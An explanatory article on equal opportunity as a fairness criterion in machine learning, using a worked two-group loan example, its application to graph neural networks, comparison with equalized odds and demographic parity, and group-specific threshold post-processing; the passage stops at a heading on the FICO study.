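# Equal opportunity as a fairness criterion and its measurement in graph neural networks

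## Classifiers, groups and graph neural networks

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for machine-learning systems that help decide who gets a benefit, such as a loan, a promotion or a college place. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires a system to identify the people who merit the benefit at the same rate in every group. Researchers later applied it to graph neural networks (GNNs), models that use a person's connections to other people as well as the person's own record.

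### Scores, thresholds and true labels

A classifier is a rule that takes the recorded facts about a case, called its features, and predicts something not yet known about it. A binary classifier predicts either 1 or 0. When a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, the features might be income, past credit and current debts. The true label, y, is 1 if the applicant goes on to repay and 0 if they default. The predicted label, ŷ, is the classifier's guess at y. By the convention of Hardt and colleagues, 1 stands for the advantaged outcome, the label that a person benefits from having predicted.

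Most classifiers compute a score, a number that rises with the likelihood that y is 1, and compare it with a threshold t. They predict 1 if the score is above t and 0 otherwise. Lenders use FICO credit scores in this way. If the score is the actual probability of repayment and both kinds of mistake cost the same, a threshold of one half gives the fewest mistakes, a standard result in *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning. A bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan would set t higher and turn away some people who would have repaid.

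Comparing groups also requires a sensitive attribute, written s, which is a characteristic such as sex, race, age or region that defines the groups. Several attributes can be combined into one; for example, two sexes and two age bands make a single attribute with four values. The classifier need not take s as an input, but leaving s out does little to hide group membership, because many other features each correlate slightly with it. *Classification* points out that enough of these features together can predict the group accurately.

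### Two groups of applicants

Suppose that 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In A, 60 applicants are qualified, meaning that their true label is 1, and in B, 30 are qualified. The classifier accepts 48 qualified and 8 unqualified people in A, and 24 qualified and 14 unqualified people in B. A confusion matrix for each group shows how many people have each of the four combinations of true and predicted label.

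| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified, rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 8 | 14 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 32 | 56 |

Five rates follow from these counts by division.

| Rate | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Selection rate | accepted ÷ all applicants | 56/100 = 56% | 38/100 = 38% |
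| True-positive rate (TPR) | qualified and accepted ÷ qualified | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | unqualified and accepted ÷ unqualified | 8/40 = 20% | 14/70 = 20% |
| Precision | qualified and accepted ÷ accepted | 48/56 ≈ 86% | 24/38 ≈ 63% |

The base rate describes the applicants and would be the same under any classifier, while the other four depend on the classifier's decisions. The TPR is easy to confuse with precision because both have the same numerator. The TPR is the share of qualified people whom the classifier accepted, while precision is the share of accepted people who were qualified. In probability notation, the TPR of group B is P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = B), where the bar means "among those for whom", and its precision is P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = B).

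The two groups have the same TPR and FPR here, but A has a selection rate 18 percentage points higher and much better precision. These differences come entirely from the base rates. B has 70 unqualified applicants and A has 40, so an FPR of 20% selects 14 unqualified applicants from B and 8 from A. B's 14 are selected alongside only 24 qualified applicants.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is 80% in both groups, but it is a poor guide to how a group fares. A classifier that rejected everyone in B would still classify 70 out of 100 applicants correctly, and its TPR for the group would be zero.

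### Graphs and message passing

A graph adds information about how the applicants relate to one another, which nothing so far has depended on. It consists of nodes, which are the objects of interest, and edges, which each join two nodes. Each node usually has its own features. In work on fairness, a node is normally a person, and an edge might be a friendship. *Fairness in Graph Mining*, a survey by Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), treats nodes as people by default.

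Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, assembled graphs of this sort. In one, the 403 nodes are NBA players and the 16,570 edges are their relationships on Twitter. The features include performance statistics, the sensitive attribute is whether a player comes from the United States or overseas, and the label is whether his salary is above the median. Two larger graphs, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, each hold more than 66,000 users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. In both, the sensitive attribute is the user's region and the label is the user's field of work.

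A GNN turns such a graph into predictions through layers of message passing. Every node starts with a representation, a list of numbers h(v), which is simply its features. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write each layer as two steps:

- **Aggregate:** m(v) = AGGREGATE{ h(u) : u is a neighbor of v }
- **Combine:** new h(v) = COMBINE( h(v), m(v) )

The aggregate step combines the representations of a node's neighbors into one message, and the second step merges that message with the node's own representation. Each layer applies the same learned functions to all nodes at once. The aggregate step has to work for any number of neighbors and give the same result regardless of their order, so it can use a sum, an average or a maximum. After one layer, a node's representation contains information about its neighbors. After two, it also contains information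 about its neighbors' neighbors, because the neighbors' representations already included that information, and after k layers it covers nodes up to k edges away. A final function converts the node's last representation into a score, and the same rates can then be computed as for any other classifier.

This pattern goes back to the first GNNs, proposed in the 2000s. Many widely used GNN designs still fit it, according to *Two-level domain-decomposition AdaGrad method for scalable training of graph neural networks* (2026).

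The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. In simplified form, a GCN layer averages a node's representation with those of its neighbors, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and sets any negative numbers to zero. For example, if an applicant earns 30,000 and has three neighbors who earn 50,000, 60,000 and 60,000, the average is 50,000. An applicant who earns 50,000 and whose neighbors all earn 50,000 has the same average. The two applicants are now identical on this feature, although one earns 20,000 more. Once a node has been averaged with its neighbors, later layers cannot separate its own information from theirs, a limitation that the textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* notes.

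The original GCN uses a weighted version of the average. If d(v) is the number of v's edges plus one, each neighbor u gets the weight 1/√(d(u)·d(v)). For a node with three edges, a neighbor that also has three edges gets a weight of 1/4, while a neighbor with 99 edges gets only 1/20. The reasoning is that a link to a node with many links carries little information. Graph attention networks (GATs), another common design, learn the weights from the data.

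To find out what the edges contribute, researchers compare a GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that processes each node's features separately. An MLP layer is a GCN layer without the averaging. Kipf and Welling ran this comparison on three citation networks, in which nodes are scientific papers, edges are citations and the label is a paper's topic. Averaged over 100 training runs, the GCN classified 81.5% of test papers correctly on Cora, and the MLP 55.1%. The figures were 70.3% and 46.5% on Citeseer, and 79.0% and 71.4% on Pubmed. The comparison is also useful for fairness, since any difference in how the two models treat groups is a sign of the graph's effect.

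### Two tasks and one graph

The examples above are all node classification, in which the model predicts the labels of nodes. In link prediction, the model is given the nodes and some of the edges, and predicts which other pairs of nodes have an edge between them. Recommending friends on a social network is an example. The terms for binary classification also apply to link prediction if each pair of nodes is treated as a case whose true label is 1 when the edge exists.

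Developers need to test a model on cases they did not use to fit it. They usually divide the data into a training set, from which the model learns its weights; a validation set, on which they choose settings such as the number of layers; and a test set, which they keep for the final measurement. They can split a table of unrelated loan applicants by assigning each row to one of the three sets. A graph is harder to split because its nodes are not independent and removing a node also removes its edges.

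The common solution for node classification is to keep the graph whole and split only the labels. On Cora, Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labeled papers for each of seven topics, or 140 of the 2,708 papers. They used 500 more labels for validation and 1,000 for testing. The features and citations of every paper, including test papers, were available throughout. A test node's label stays hidden during training, but the node can still influence the model because its features pass along its edges into the representations of training nodes. *Graph Neural Networks in Practice*, a chapter of the same textbook as *The Graph Neural Network Model*, calls such nodes transductive test nodes. It contrasts them with inductive test nodes, which developers leave out of the graph, along with their edges, during training. Inductive testing is closer to the position of a bank that will assess future applicants.

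Dai and Wang likewise split the nodes of a single graph. They trained on 500 labels in each Pokec graph and 100 in the NBA graph. They drew the validation and test sets from the nodes whose label and sensitive attribute were both known, using 25% of these for validation and 50% for testing. The NBA test set therefore contains at most about 200 players. In link prediction, developers instead hold back some of the edges, train the model on the rest, and test whether it can recover the missing ones.

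### Two kinds of homophily

Averaging over neighbors helps prediction when neighbors resemble each other, and in social networks they often do. People tend to befriend others with similar interests, ages and backgrounds. The name for this tendency is homophily, and a graph of people has at least two kinds of it that matter here. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, define both as a share of edges:

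- **Label homophily** is the number of edges that join two nodes with the same true label, divided by the number of all edges.
- **Sensitive homophily** is the number of edges that join two nodes of the same group, divided by the number of all edges.

When label homophily is low, a node's neighbors mostly have the other label. Mixing in their features can blur the node's own, so a GNN may do no better than an MLP. Sensitive homophily matters for fairness because, when it is high, message passing mixes each person's features mainly with those of others in the same group.

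Dai and Wang counted 12,169 of the 16,570 edges in the NBA graph as connecting nodes in the same group, a sensitive homophily of about 73%. In Pokec-z, the count is 842,961 of 882,765, or about 95%. Jiang and colleagues report slightly lower figures for the same graphs, 72.37% and 95.06%.

These percentages need a baseline, because if one group is much larger than the other, most edges will fall within it even when people choose their contacts without regard to group. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, give the example of a graph of 100 nodes with edges drawn at random. The expected share of same-class edges is the sum of the squared class proportions. This is 0.5 for two classes of 50 nodes each and about 0.96 (0.98² + 0.02²) for classes of 98 and 2, although neither graph has any homophily in the ordinary sense.

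By the same calculation, random edges would put about 61% of the NBA graph's edges within a group, because its larger group is 2.77 times the size of the smaller. The observed 73% is therefore a modest excess. In Pokec-z the ratio is 1.84 and the baseline about 54%, far below the observed 95%. Adjusted homophily subtracts this baseline from the observed share and divides by the largest possible excess, so that random edges score 0 and a graph with no cross-group edges scores 1. The exact formula uses each group's share of edge ends. If group sizes are used instead, the NBA graph scores roughly 0.3 and Pokec-z roughly 0.9. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that this measure is also flawed, because removing an edge between unlike nodes can sometimes lower it, and they proposed a replacement. Most fairness papers nevertheless report the raw share.

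Label homophily and sensitive homophily can differ widely within one graph. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists both for German, a credit graph of 1,000 people and 22,242 edges in which the label is good or bad credit and the sensitive attribute is gender. Its label homophily is 0.59 and its sensitive homophily is 0.81, so a GCN that averages over those edges mixes people of the same gender more often than people with the same credit standing.

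## What equal opportunity requires of a classifier

The lender in the two-group example has a true-positive rate of 80% in both groups, so its decisions satisfy equal opportunity, which depends on no other rate in the table. Hardt and colleagues define the criterion for a binary predictor, and in the notation used for the loan example it reads:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = B)

Equal opportunity requires that qualified people, those whose true label is 1, have the same chance of a prediction of 1 whichever group they belong to. The false-negative rate, the share of qualified people the classifier rejects, is one minus the true-positive rate, so equal true-positive rates also mean equal false-negative rates. Here the false-negative rate is 20% in both groups.

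### A relaxation of equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues reach this definition by weakening a stricter one, equalized odds. Equalized odds requires ŷ and s to be independent given y: once a person's true label is known, their group carries no further information about the prediction. With binary labels and two groups, this comes to two equations:

- **For y = 1:** P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = B)
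- **For y = 0:** P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, s = B)

The top line requires equal true-positive rates and the bottom line equal false-positive rates. Equal opportunity requires only the first. The lender's original decisions meet both conditions, since the false-positive rate is 20% in each group. If the lender instead accepts 28 of the 70 unqualified applicants in group B, up from 14, the false-positive rate in B rises to 40% and equalized odds fails. Equal opportunity still holds because the lender's decisions about the 30 qualified applicants in B haven't changed.

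Hardt and colleagues apply the condition only to people with y = 1 because 1 stands for the advantaged outcome. In lending, they want people who would repay to have an equal opportunity of getting the loan, and they set no requirement for people who would default. *Classification* describes a false negative in such a setting as a denied opportunity. The weaker condition also leaves the lender more room to make accurate decisions, and in Hardt and colleagues' study of credit scores it reduced profit less than equalized odds did. Google's online lesson *Fairness* recommends equal opportunity when one label is clearly preferred, and equalized odds when it is equally important to predict both labels correctly.

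Both criteria treat the true label as a measure of merit. They compare groups only among applicants with the same label, who are treated as having an equal claim to acceptance, so they allow a higher selection rate for a group with a larger share of qualified members. The criteria are therefore only as good as the label, and Hardt and colleagues warn that its measurement may be biased.

### The case against demographic parity

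Demographic parity was already a common criterion when Hardt and colleagues wrote. It requires equal selection rates, P(ŷ = 1 | s = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = B), and does not use the true label. Their objections to it follow earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

One objection to demographic parity is that a lender can satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and arbitrarily in the other. Suppose the lender accepts 40 people from each group. In A it picks 40 qualified applicants, and in B it picks 40 applicants at random, which on average yields 12 qualified and 28 unqualified people. The selection rate is 40% in both groups, but the true-positive rate is 67% in A and 40% in B. This can happen unintentionally, since a classifier with very little training data on group B may do little better than random selection there.

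*Classification* adds that careless selection can do lasting damage. Its example is a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another. The second group's recruits perform worse on average, so the group acquires a poor track record that the company created. The chapter compares this to the "glass cliff", the finding that firms are more likely to appoint women and people of color as chief executive when the firm is already struggling.

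Equal opportunity rules out the 40-name lottery but not every lottery. If the lender drew two-thirds of group B by lot, it would accept about 20 of the 30 qualified applicants, matching the 67% in A, along with about 47 of the 70 unqualified ones. Equalized odds would rule this out, since the false-positive rates are 0% in A and 67% in B. Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity in such cases because it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions. A lender free to maximize profit can turn away a group it predicts badly, denying loans to the group's qualified members. Under equal opportunity, it must accept enough of that group to match the others, so its poor predictions reduce its own profit. This is a good argument about incentives, but it does not remove the worry about track records, because the 47 bad loans would still count against group B.

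The other objection is that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the loan example, a perfect classifier would accept 60% of A and 30% of B. To equalize selection rates, the lender would have to reject qualified people in A, accept unqualified people in B, or both, and any common rate would produce at least 30 mistakes among the 200 applicants. Hardt and colleagues argue that a predictor that matches what actually happens can hardly be discriminatory.

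That argument depends on the recorded outcomes being sound. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, replies that data collection can disadvantage one group. His example is the profiling of particular populations, which can distort recorded trends in reoffending. A predictor that matched such records perfectly would reproduce the distortion, while requiring more equal outcomes might counteract it. McNamara connects this dispute to the political one over redistribution and doubts that either side will win outright. His reply also applies to equal opportunity, because distorted labels also distort the true-positive rate.

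### Why leaving out the sensitive attribute is not enough

A simpler proposal, called fairness through unawareness, is to withhold s from the classifier. Hardt and colleagues reject it because other features can still reveal a person's group, a problem they call redundant encodings. A classifier retrained without s can therefore make essentially the same decisions as one that relied on it.

*Classification* illustrates this with an imaginary start-up that predicts people's income from their genomes. DNA contains information about ancestry, which correlates with income in the United States, so the model would use ancestry even if nobody supplied it. Deleting a few genetic markers would not prevent this, because the information is spread across many others. The chapter also warns that removing a sensitive attribute can do harm where it has a legitimate use, as in some decisions about medication.

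Equal opportunity restricts a classifier's results, not its inputs, so a classifier can violate it without receiving s or satisfy it while using s. Hardt and colleagues' method uses s to set a separate score threshold for each group. Computing the rates also requires knowing each person's group, which Google counts as a drawback because many datasets contain no demographic information.

### Perfect and constant predictors

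A perfect predictor (ŷ = y for everyone) predicts 1 for every person whose true label is 1, so its true-positive rate is 100% in every group, whatever the base rates. If an imperfect classifier finds at least 95% of the qualified people in each group, its true-positive rates cannot differ by more than 5 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues mean this when they describe their criterion as aligned with the ordinary aim of building accurate predictors.

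Useless predictors can also satisfy equal opportunity. A lender that accepts everyone has a true-positive rate of 100% in each group, and one that rejects everyone has a rate of 0%. A lender that ignores the applications and accepts each person with probability 0.3 has an expected rate of 30% in each group. All three also satisfy equalized odds and demographic parity, at least on average in the random case. A gap of zero therefore doesn't show whether a classifier is any good, so Hardt and colleagues look for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the criterion. *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for GNNs and reports that one model trained for fairness predicted 1 for almost everyone.

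### Which outcome counts as 1

The 2016 definition works as intended only if 1 stands for the advantaged outcome. Suppose a programmer at the bank codes default as 1 and repayment as 0. The new labels are y′ = 1 − y and ŷ′ = 1 − ŷ, and for each group:

P(ŷ′ = 1 | y′ = 1, s) = P(ŷ = 0 | y = 0, s) = 1 − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, s)

The left side is the true-positive rate under the new coding, and the right side is one minus the false-positive rate under the old coding. Equal opportunity under the new coding therefore requires equal false-positive rates under the old one. The lender that was lax with group B illustrates the difference.

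| Label 1 means | Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay | True-positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Will repay | False-positive rate | 8/40 = 20% | 28/70 = 40% |
| Will default | True-positive rate | 32/40 = 80% | 42/70 = 60% |
| Will default | False-positive rate | 12/60 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |

The same 200 decisions satisfy equal opportunity when repayment is coded as 1 and violate it when default is coded as 1. The choice of coding doesn't affect whether equalized odds holds, because swapping the labels only exchanges its two equations. It doesn't affect demographic parity either. *Classification* notes that lenders often treat default as the positive class, and that this reversal frequently causes confusion.

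Predictions of reoffending have the same difficulty. In McNamara's running example, 1 means that a person reoffended, and he describes equality of opportunity as equal false-positive rates among people who did not reoffend. This fits the purpose of the 2016 formula, though it does not match the formula literally. The people who merit the good outcome are those who will not reoffend, and the false-positive rate is the share of them whom the system wrongly marks as high risk. If "did not reoffend" is coded as 1, his description and the formula agree.

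Other work mixes the two codings. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tests four models for equal opportunity, which it describes as equal false-negative rates. But its formula compares how often the models predict a return to prison for Black and white people who will not return, which is a false-positive rate under the study's own coding. The racial disparities it reports, from 0.042 for logistic regression to 0.088 for a random forest, therefore concern people wrongly predicted to return.

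### When a prediction of 1 does harm

In fraud detection, the label 1 usually means fraud, and a prediction of 1 blocks the applicant. The 2016 formula therefore requires a bank to catch the same share of fraudsters in every group, which does not protect honest applicants whose group the bank flags too often. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) still uses "equality of opportunity" to mean catching equal shares of fraudsters. It measures the treatment of honest applicants separately, by comparing false-positive rates. When these rates are equal, the classifier satisfies predictive equality.

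*FairGBM* (2022) uses different criteria for different tasks. On census data, it equalizes false-negative rates between genders, which is equal opportunity. On more than 500,000 bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, it equalizes false-positive rates between age groups, because a positive prediction denies the applicant an account. *Turning the Tables* (2022), which presents datasets on bank-account fraud, also compares false-positive rates, dividing the lowest group rate by the highest. As a general rule, *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing predictions, recommends examining who is wrongly missed if the intervention is assistive and who is wrongly selected if it is punitive.

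Equal opportunity is appropriate when a positive prediction helps the person, even if the condition it predicts is bad. A sick person benefits when a test detects their disease, so *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) recommends equal opportunity for disease detection. If a test detects 90% of cases in one group and 60% in another, sick people in the second group are four times as likely to go undiagnosed (40% versus 10%). For criminal risk assessment, where a prediction of 1 can lead to detention, the paper recommends predictive equality.

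The positive class is not always obvious in graph datasets. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) introduced three datasets that later papers often use: the German credit graph, a graph of defendants released on bail, and a graph of credit-card customers. Its main text describes the tasks as predicting good or bad credit risk, bail or no bail, and default or no default, without stating which label is 1. Ye and colleagues treat a false positive on the credit-card graph as a customer wrongly predicted to default, but on the other two as a risky borrower or defendant wrongly judged safe. On that reading, the equal opportunity formula measures how evenly a model identifies defaulters across groups on the credit-card graph, and how evenly it identifies reliable people on the other two. Comparing results across these graphs therefore requires checking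 the labels in the data.

### Two criteria with one abbreviation

"EO" can stand for equal opportunity or equalized odds. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses it for equal opportunity, while *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) uses EO for equalized odds and EOP for equal opportunity.

The symbol ΔEO is also used for two different measures. In papers on GNNs it usually means the equal-opportunity gap, the absolute difference between two groups' true-positive rates, as in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026). *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias with Limited Annotations* (2022) uses it for equalized odds and adds the gap in false-positive rates to the gap in true-positive rates. If repayment is coded as 1, the lender that was lax with group B has a ΔEO of 0 by the first formula and 20 percentage points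 by the second.

A paper's verbal definition can also differ from its formula. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes equal opportunity as independence of the prediction from the sensitive attribute given the true label, which is equalized odds, but its formula for ΔEO uses only people whose true label is 1. *FairLRF* (2025), a paper on compressing neural networks to make them fairer, avoids both the shared abbreviation and the coding problem by including the label in the name. It uses EOpp1 for differences in true-positive rates, EOpp0 for differences in true-negative rates, and EOdd for equalized odds.

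## Setting thresholds to equalize true-positive rates

If a lender's classifier finds qualified people at different rates in different groups, the lender can correct this without retraining the classifier. Hardt and colleagues proposed keeping the scores as they are and giving each group its own threshold. This is a form of post-processing, which means adjusting a trained model's output. To choose the thresholds, the lender needs past cases with known scores, groups and true labels. After that, it needs only an applicant's score and group to make a decision.

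### A curve for each group

Suppose the lender scores the same 200 applicants from 0 to 100, and the score predicts repayment less accurately for group B than for group A. Each threshold gives a TPR and an FPR for each group.

| Threshold | TPR in A | FPR in A | TPR in B | FPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 60 | 70% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 50 | 80% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| 40 | 90% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
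| 30 | 95% | 60% | 90% | 60% |

A group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. Each threshold gives one point. The curve starts at 0% on both axes, where the threshold is so high that the lender rejects everyone, and ends at 100% on both, where the lender accepts everyone. Accepting people at random would give the diagonal between those corners, so a curve far above the diagonal means the score separates qualified from unqualified people well.

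A's curve lies above B's. At an FPR of 20%, for instance, the lender identifies 80% of the qualified people in A but only 50% in B. Base rates don't cause this difference, because the TPR is calculated only from qualified people and the FPR only from unqualified ones.

With a single threshold of 50, the TPR is 80% in A and 70% in B, a gap of 10 percentage points. The lender makes 29 bad loans and rejects 21 qualified applicants, for a total of 50 mistakes.

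### Searching for the best common rate

To close the gap at the lowest cost, the lender goes through four steps:

1. Pick a target TPR, τ.
2. Find the threshold on each group's curve that gives τ, and read off the FPR at that point.
3. Compute the expected loss.
4. Repeat with other targets until the loss is as low as possible.

If accepting an unqualified person costs c₀ and rejecting a qualified one costs c₁, the expected loss per applicant is:

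L(τ) = c₁ · P(y = 1) · (1 − τ) + c₀ · [ P(y = 0, s = A) · FPR(A, τ) + P(y = 0, s = B) · FPR(B, τ) ]

The target alone determines how many qualified people the lender rejects, while the number of unqualified people it accepts to reach that target depends on the curves. When both costs are 1, the loss is the number of mistakes divided by the number of applicants.

| Target TPR | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Unqualified, accepted | Qualified, rejected | Mistakes |
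|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 60 | 16 | 45 | 61 |
| 70% | 60 | 50 | 25 | 27 | 52 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 58 | 9 | 67 |

Of the four targets, 70% produces the fewest mistakes, two more than the single threshold. But the best target depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a bad loan costs three times as much as a missed good one, the totals become 93, 102, 126 and 183, and 50% is the cheapest target.

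The lender doesn't have to try every target, because the loss is convex in τ, falling to a minimum and then rising. To raise the TPR further, the lender must accept people with lower scores, among whom there are more unqualified people for every qualified one. This assumes that a higher score always means a higher chance of repayment. Where that fails, the lender can restore convexity by choosing at random between two thresholds.

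Because the loss is convex, the lender can find the best target true-positive rate with a ternary search. Each round, the lender computes the loss at two targets, one-third and two-thirds of the way along the range, and discards the end third next to the target with the higher loss. After ten rounds, a range that began at 0–100% is less than 2 percentage points wide.

A formula for the thresholds exists when the score is the true probability of repayment and both mistakes cost the same. Let q(A) be the share of all applicants who are qualified members of A, and q(B) the same for B. If A starts with the higher TPR, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, derive thresholds equivalent to:

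t(A) = 1 / (2 − λ/q(A)) and t(B) = 1 / (2 + λ/q(B))

The number λ controls the strength of the correction. At λ = 0, both thresholds are one half. In the loan example, q(A) is 0.3 and q(B) is 0.15, so λ = 0.1 would raise A's threshold to 0.6 and lower B's to 0.375. Sharma and colleagues search for the λ that gives the required gap, so a lender can also use the formula to narrow the gap without closing it.

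### Why equalized odds needs random decisions

Equal opportunity requires the same TPR for every group, which means a point at the same height on each group's ROC curve. If the curves are continuous, every group has a threshold that reaches that height, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. Equalized odds also requires the same FPR, so all groups must share the same point. Two ROC curves may have no point in common except the corners, where the lender accepts everyone or no one.

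Hardt and colleagues' solution is to make some decisions at random. By choosing randomly between two thresholds, a lender can reach any point on the straight line between two points of an ROC curve, and therefore any point between the curve and the diagonal.

Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 40 in B, for a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 40%. It can match both rates in A by accepting everyone who scores above 60 and a random third of the rest. In A, 42 qualified and 4 unqualified applicants score above 60. The random third adds, on average, 6 of the other 18 qualified applicants and 12 of the other 36 unqualified ones. This brings the totals to 48 of the 60 qualified applicants (80%) and 16 of the 40 unqualified ones (40%).

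Equal opportunity would let the lender use a fixed threshold of 50 in A, which accepts the same number of qualified people and only 8 unqualified ones. The lottery adds bad loans in A only to match the errors in B. In general, equalized odds restricts every group to the region below all the ROC curves, so the best trade-off follows whichever curve is lowest at each FPR. In this example, the best equalized-odds rule makes 60 mistakes on average, compared with 52 under equal opportunity.

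### Working from decisions alone

If a developer has a classifier's predictions but not its scores, each group has only one known point on the ROC plot, and the developer can correct the predictions only by reversing some of them at random. Hardt and colleagues describe any such correction with four probabilities, two for each group: the chance of accepting a person whom the classifier accepted, and the chance of accepting a person whom it rejected.

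The error rates and the expected loss are linear in these four numbers, so finding the best values is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Equal opportunity adds one equation to the program, and equalized odds adds two.

If the lender knows only who scored above 50, it can equalize the TPRs with the fewest expected mistakes by rejecting a random eighth of the people it would have accepted in A. This lowers A's TPR from 80% to 70% and brings the expected number of mistakes to 55. If the lender knew the scores, it could instead reject the lowest-scoring of these people and make 52 mistakes.

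### How close the method comes to the best fair classifier

Post-processing uses only an applicant's score and group. Hardt and colleagues prove that this loses nothing if the score is the Bayes-optimal score R\*, the true probability that y is 1 given all of the applicant's features and their group. Some rule based only on R\* and the group satisfies equal opportunity with as low an expected loss as any classifier that satisfies it using all the features. The same holds for equalized odds.

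The proof starts with the best fair classifier of any kind. It replaces each applicant's features with those of a random person who has the same R\* and the same group, then applies the classifier. People with the same R\* are equally likely to repay, so the swap leaves the error rates and the expected loss unchanged. The resulting rule depends on the applicant only through R\* and the group.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend this kind of result to partial fairness. They consider fairness measures that compare one average per group, which include the TPR gap but not equalized odds. Under these measures, every decision rule with the best possible trade-off between fairness and the decision-maker's goals applies a fixed threshold to the true probability in each group, whether developers arrive at the rule by changing the data, the training or the output.

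Real scores only approximate R\*, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the cost of an imperfect score R:

expected loss using R ≤ lowest expected loss of any fair classifier + 2√2 · d(R, R\*)

The distance d is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of people whom R and R\* place above it, measured among people with the same group and true label. If d is 0.01, the extra loss is at most about 0.028, or 2.8 more mistakes per 100 people when each mistake has a loss of 1. The proof assumes that no mistake has a loss above 1 and that the developer knows the joint distribution of scores, groups and labels exactly. A lender can't compute d because it doesn't know R\*. The bound compares the corrected classifier only with other fair classifiers, and even the best of those may be inaccurate if the features are poor.

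### When correction after training fails

An accurate score can lack the information that a fair classifier needs. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case with one feature, x, and two groups, 0 and 1. Half of all people have a true label of 1. In one version, x equals the true label for 90% of people, and the group number equals it for 95%.

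A yes-or-no classifier trained to make the fewest mistakes uses the group alone. It accepts everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, so the TPRs are 100% and 0%. Because the prediction contains no information beyond the group, post-processing can equalize the rates only by accepting the same share of each group at random, which is wrong half the time. A classifier that used x alone would have a TPR of 90% in both groups and be wrong for only 10% of people. Woodworth and colleagues state the result for equalized odds, but the same numbers hold for equal opportunity.

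This is consistent with the optimality theorem because the theorem starts from probabilities, while the correction started from yes-or-no predictions, which had already lost that information. In group 0, the probability of a true label of 1 is about 32% when x is 1 and 0.6% when x is 0. In group 1, the probabilities are about 99% and 68%. Thresholds of 20% for group 0 and 80% for group 1 would accept exactly the people with x = 1.

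Training a model to predict probabilities does not always solve the problem. In another example, Woodworth and colleagues restrict training to simple linear models. If the model can use only one input, training selects the group instead of x. Correcting the model's output then produces a constant prediction with a squared error of 0.25, although a fair model based on x would have an error of at most 0.09.

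Their remedy is to train on half of the data with an approximate fairness constraint, then use the other half for post-processing. The amount of data required is inversely proportional to the share of people in the rarest combination of group and label, and halving the permitted gap roughly quadruples it. The constrained training step is computationally intractable for most useful types of model, so they also propose a weaker criterion based on correlations.

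*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) likewise gives theoretical conditions under which changing the features before classification works better than correcting the output. The comparison concerns equalized odds and a correction that uses only the final predictions, so it does not apply to thresholds on a full score.

Experimental results for post-processing have been more favorable. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly US census data, and compared them on accuracy and equalized odds. In each test, they took the most accurate model and varied its group thresholds to allow different gaps in error rates between groups. The adjusted models were at least as accurate as every other model at the same level of fairness, within the margin of error.

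Hardt co-wrote the 2016 method, but the comparison was fair, with 50 different settings tried for each competing method. On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate starting model came from a method designed for fairness. Cruz and Hardt suggest that modern models produce nearly optimal scores on tables of this kind, which would explain why the counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues did not arise. They did not test other kinds of data, where a model's scores may be further from R\*.

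### The FICO study

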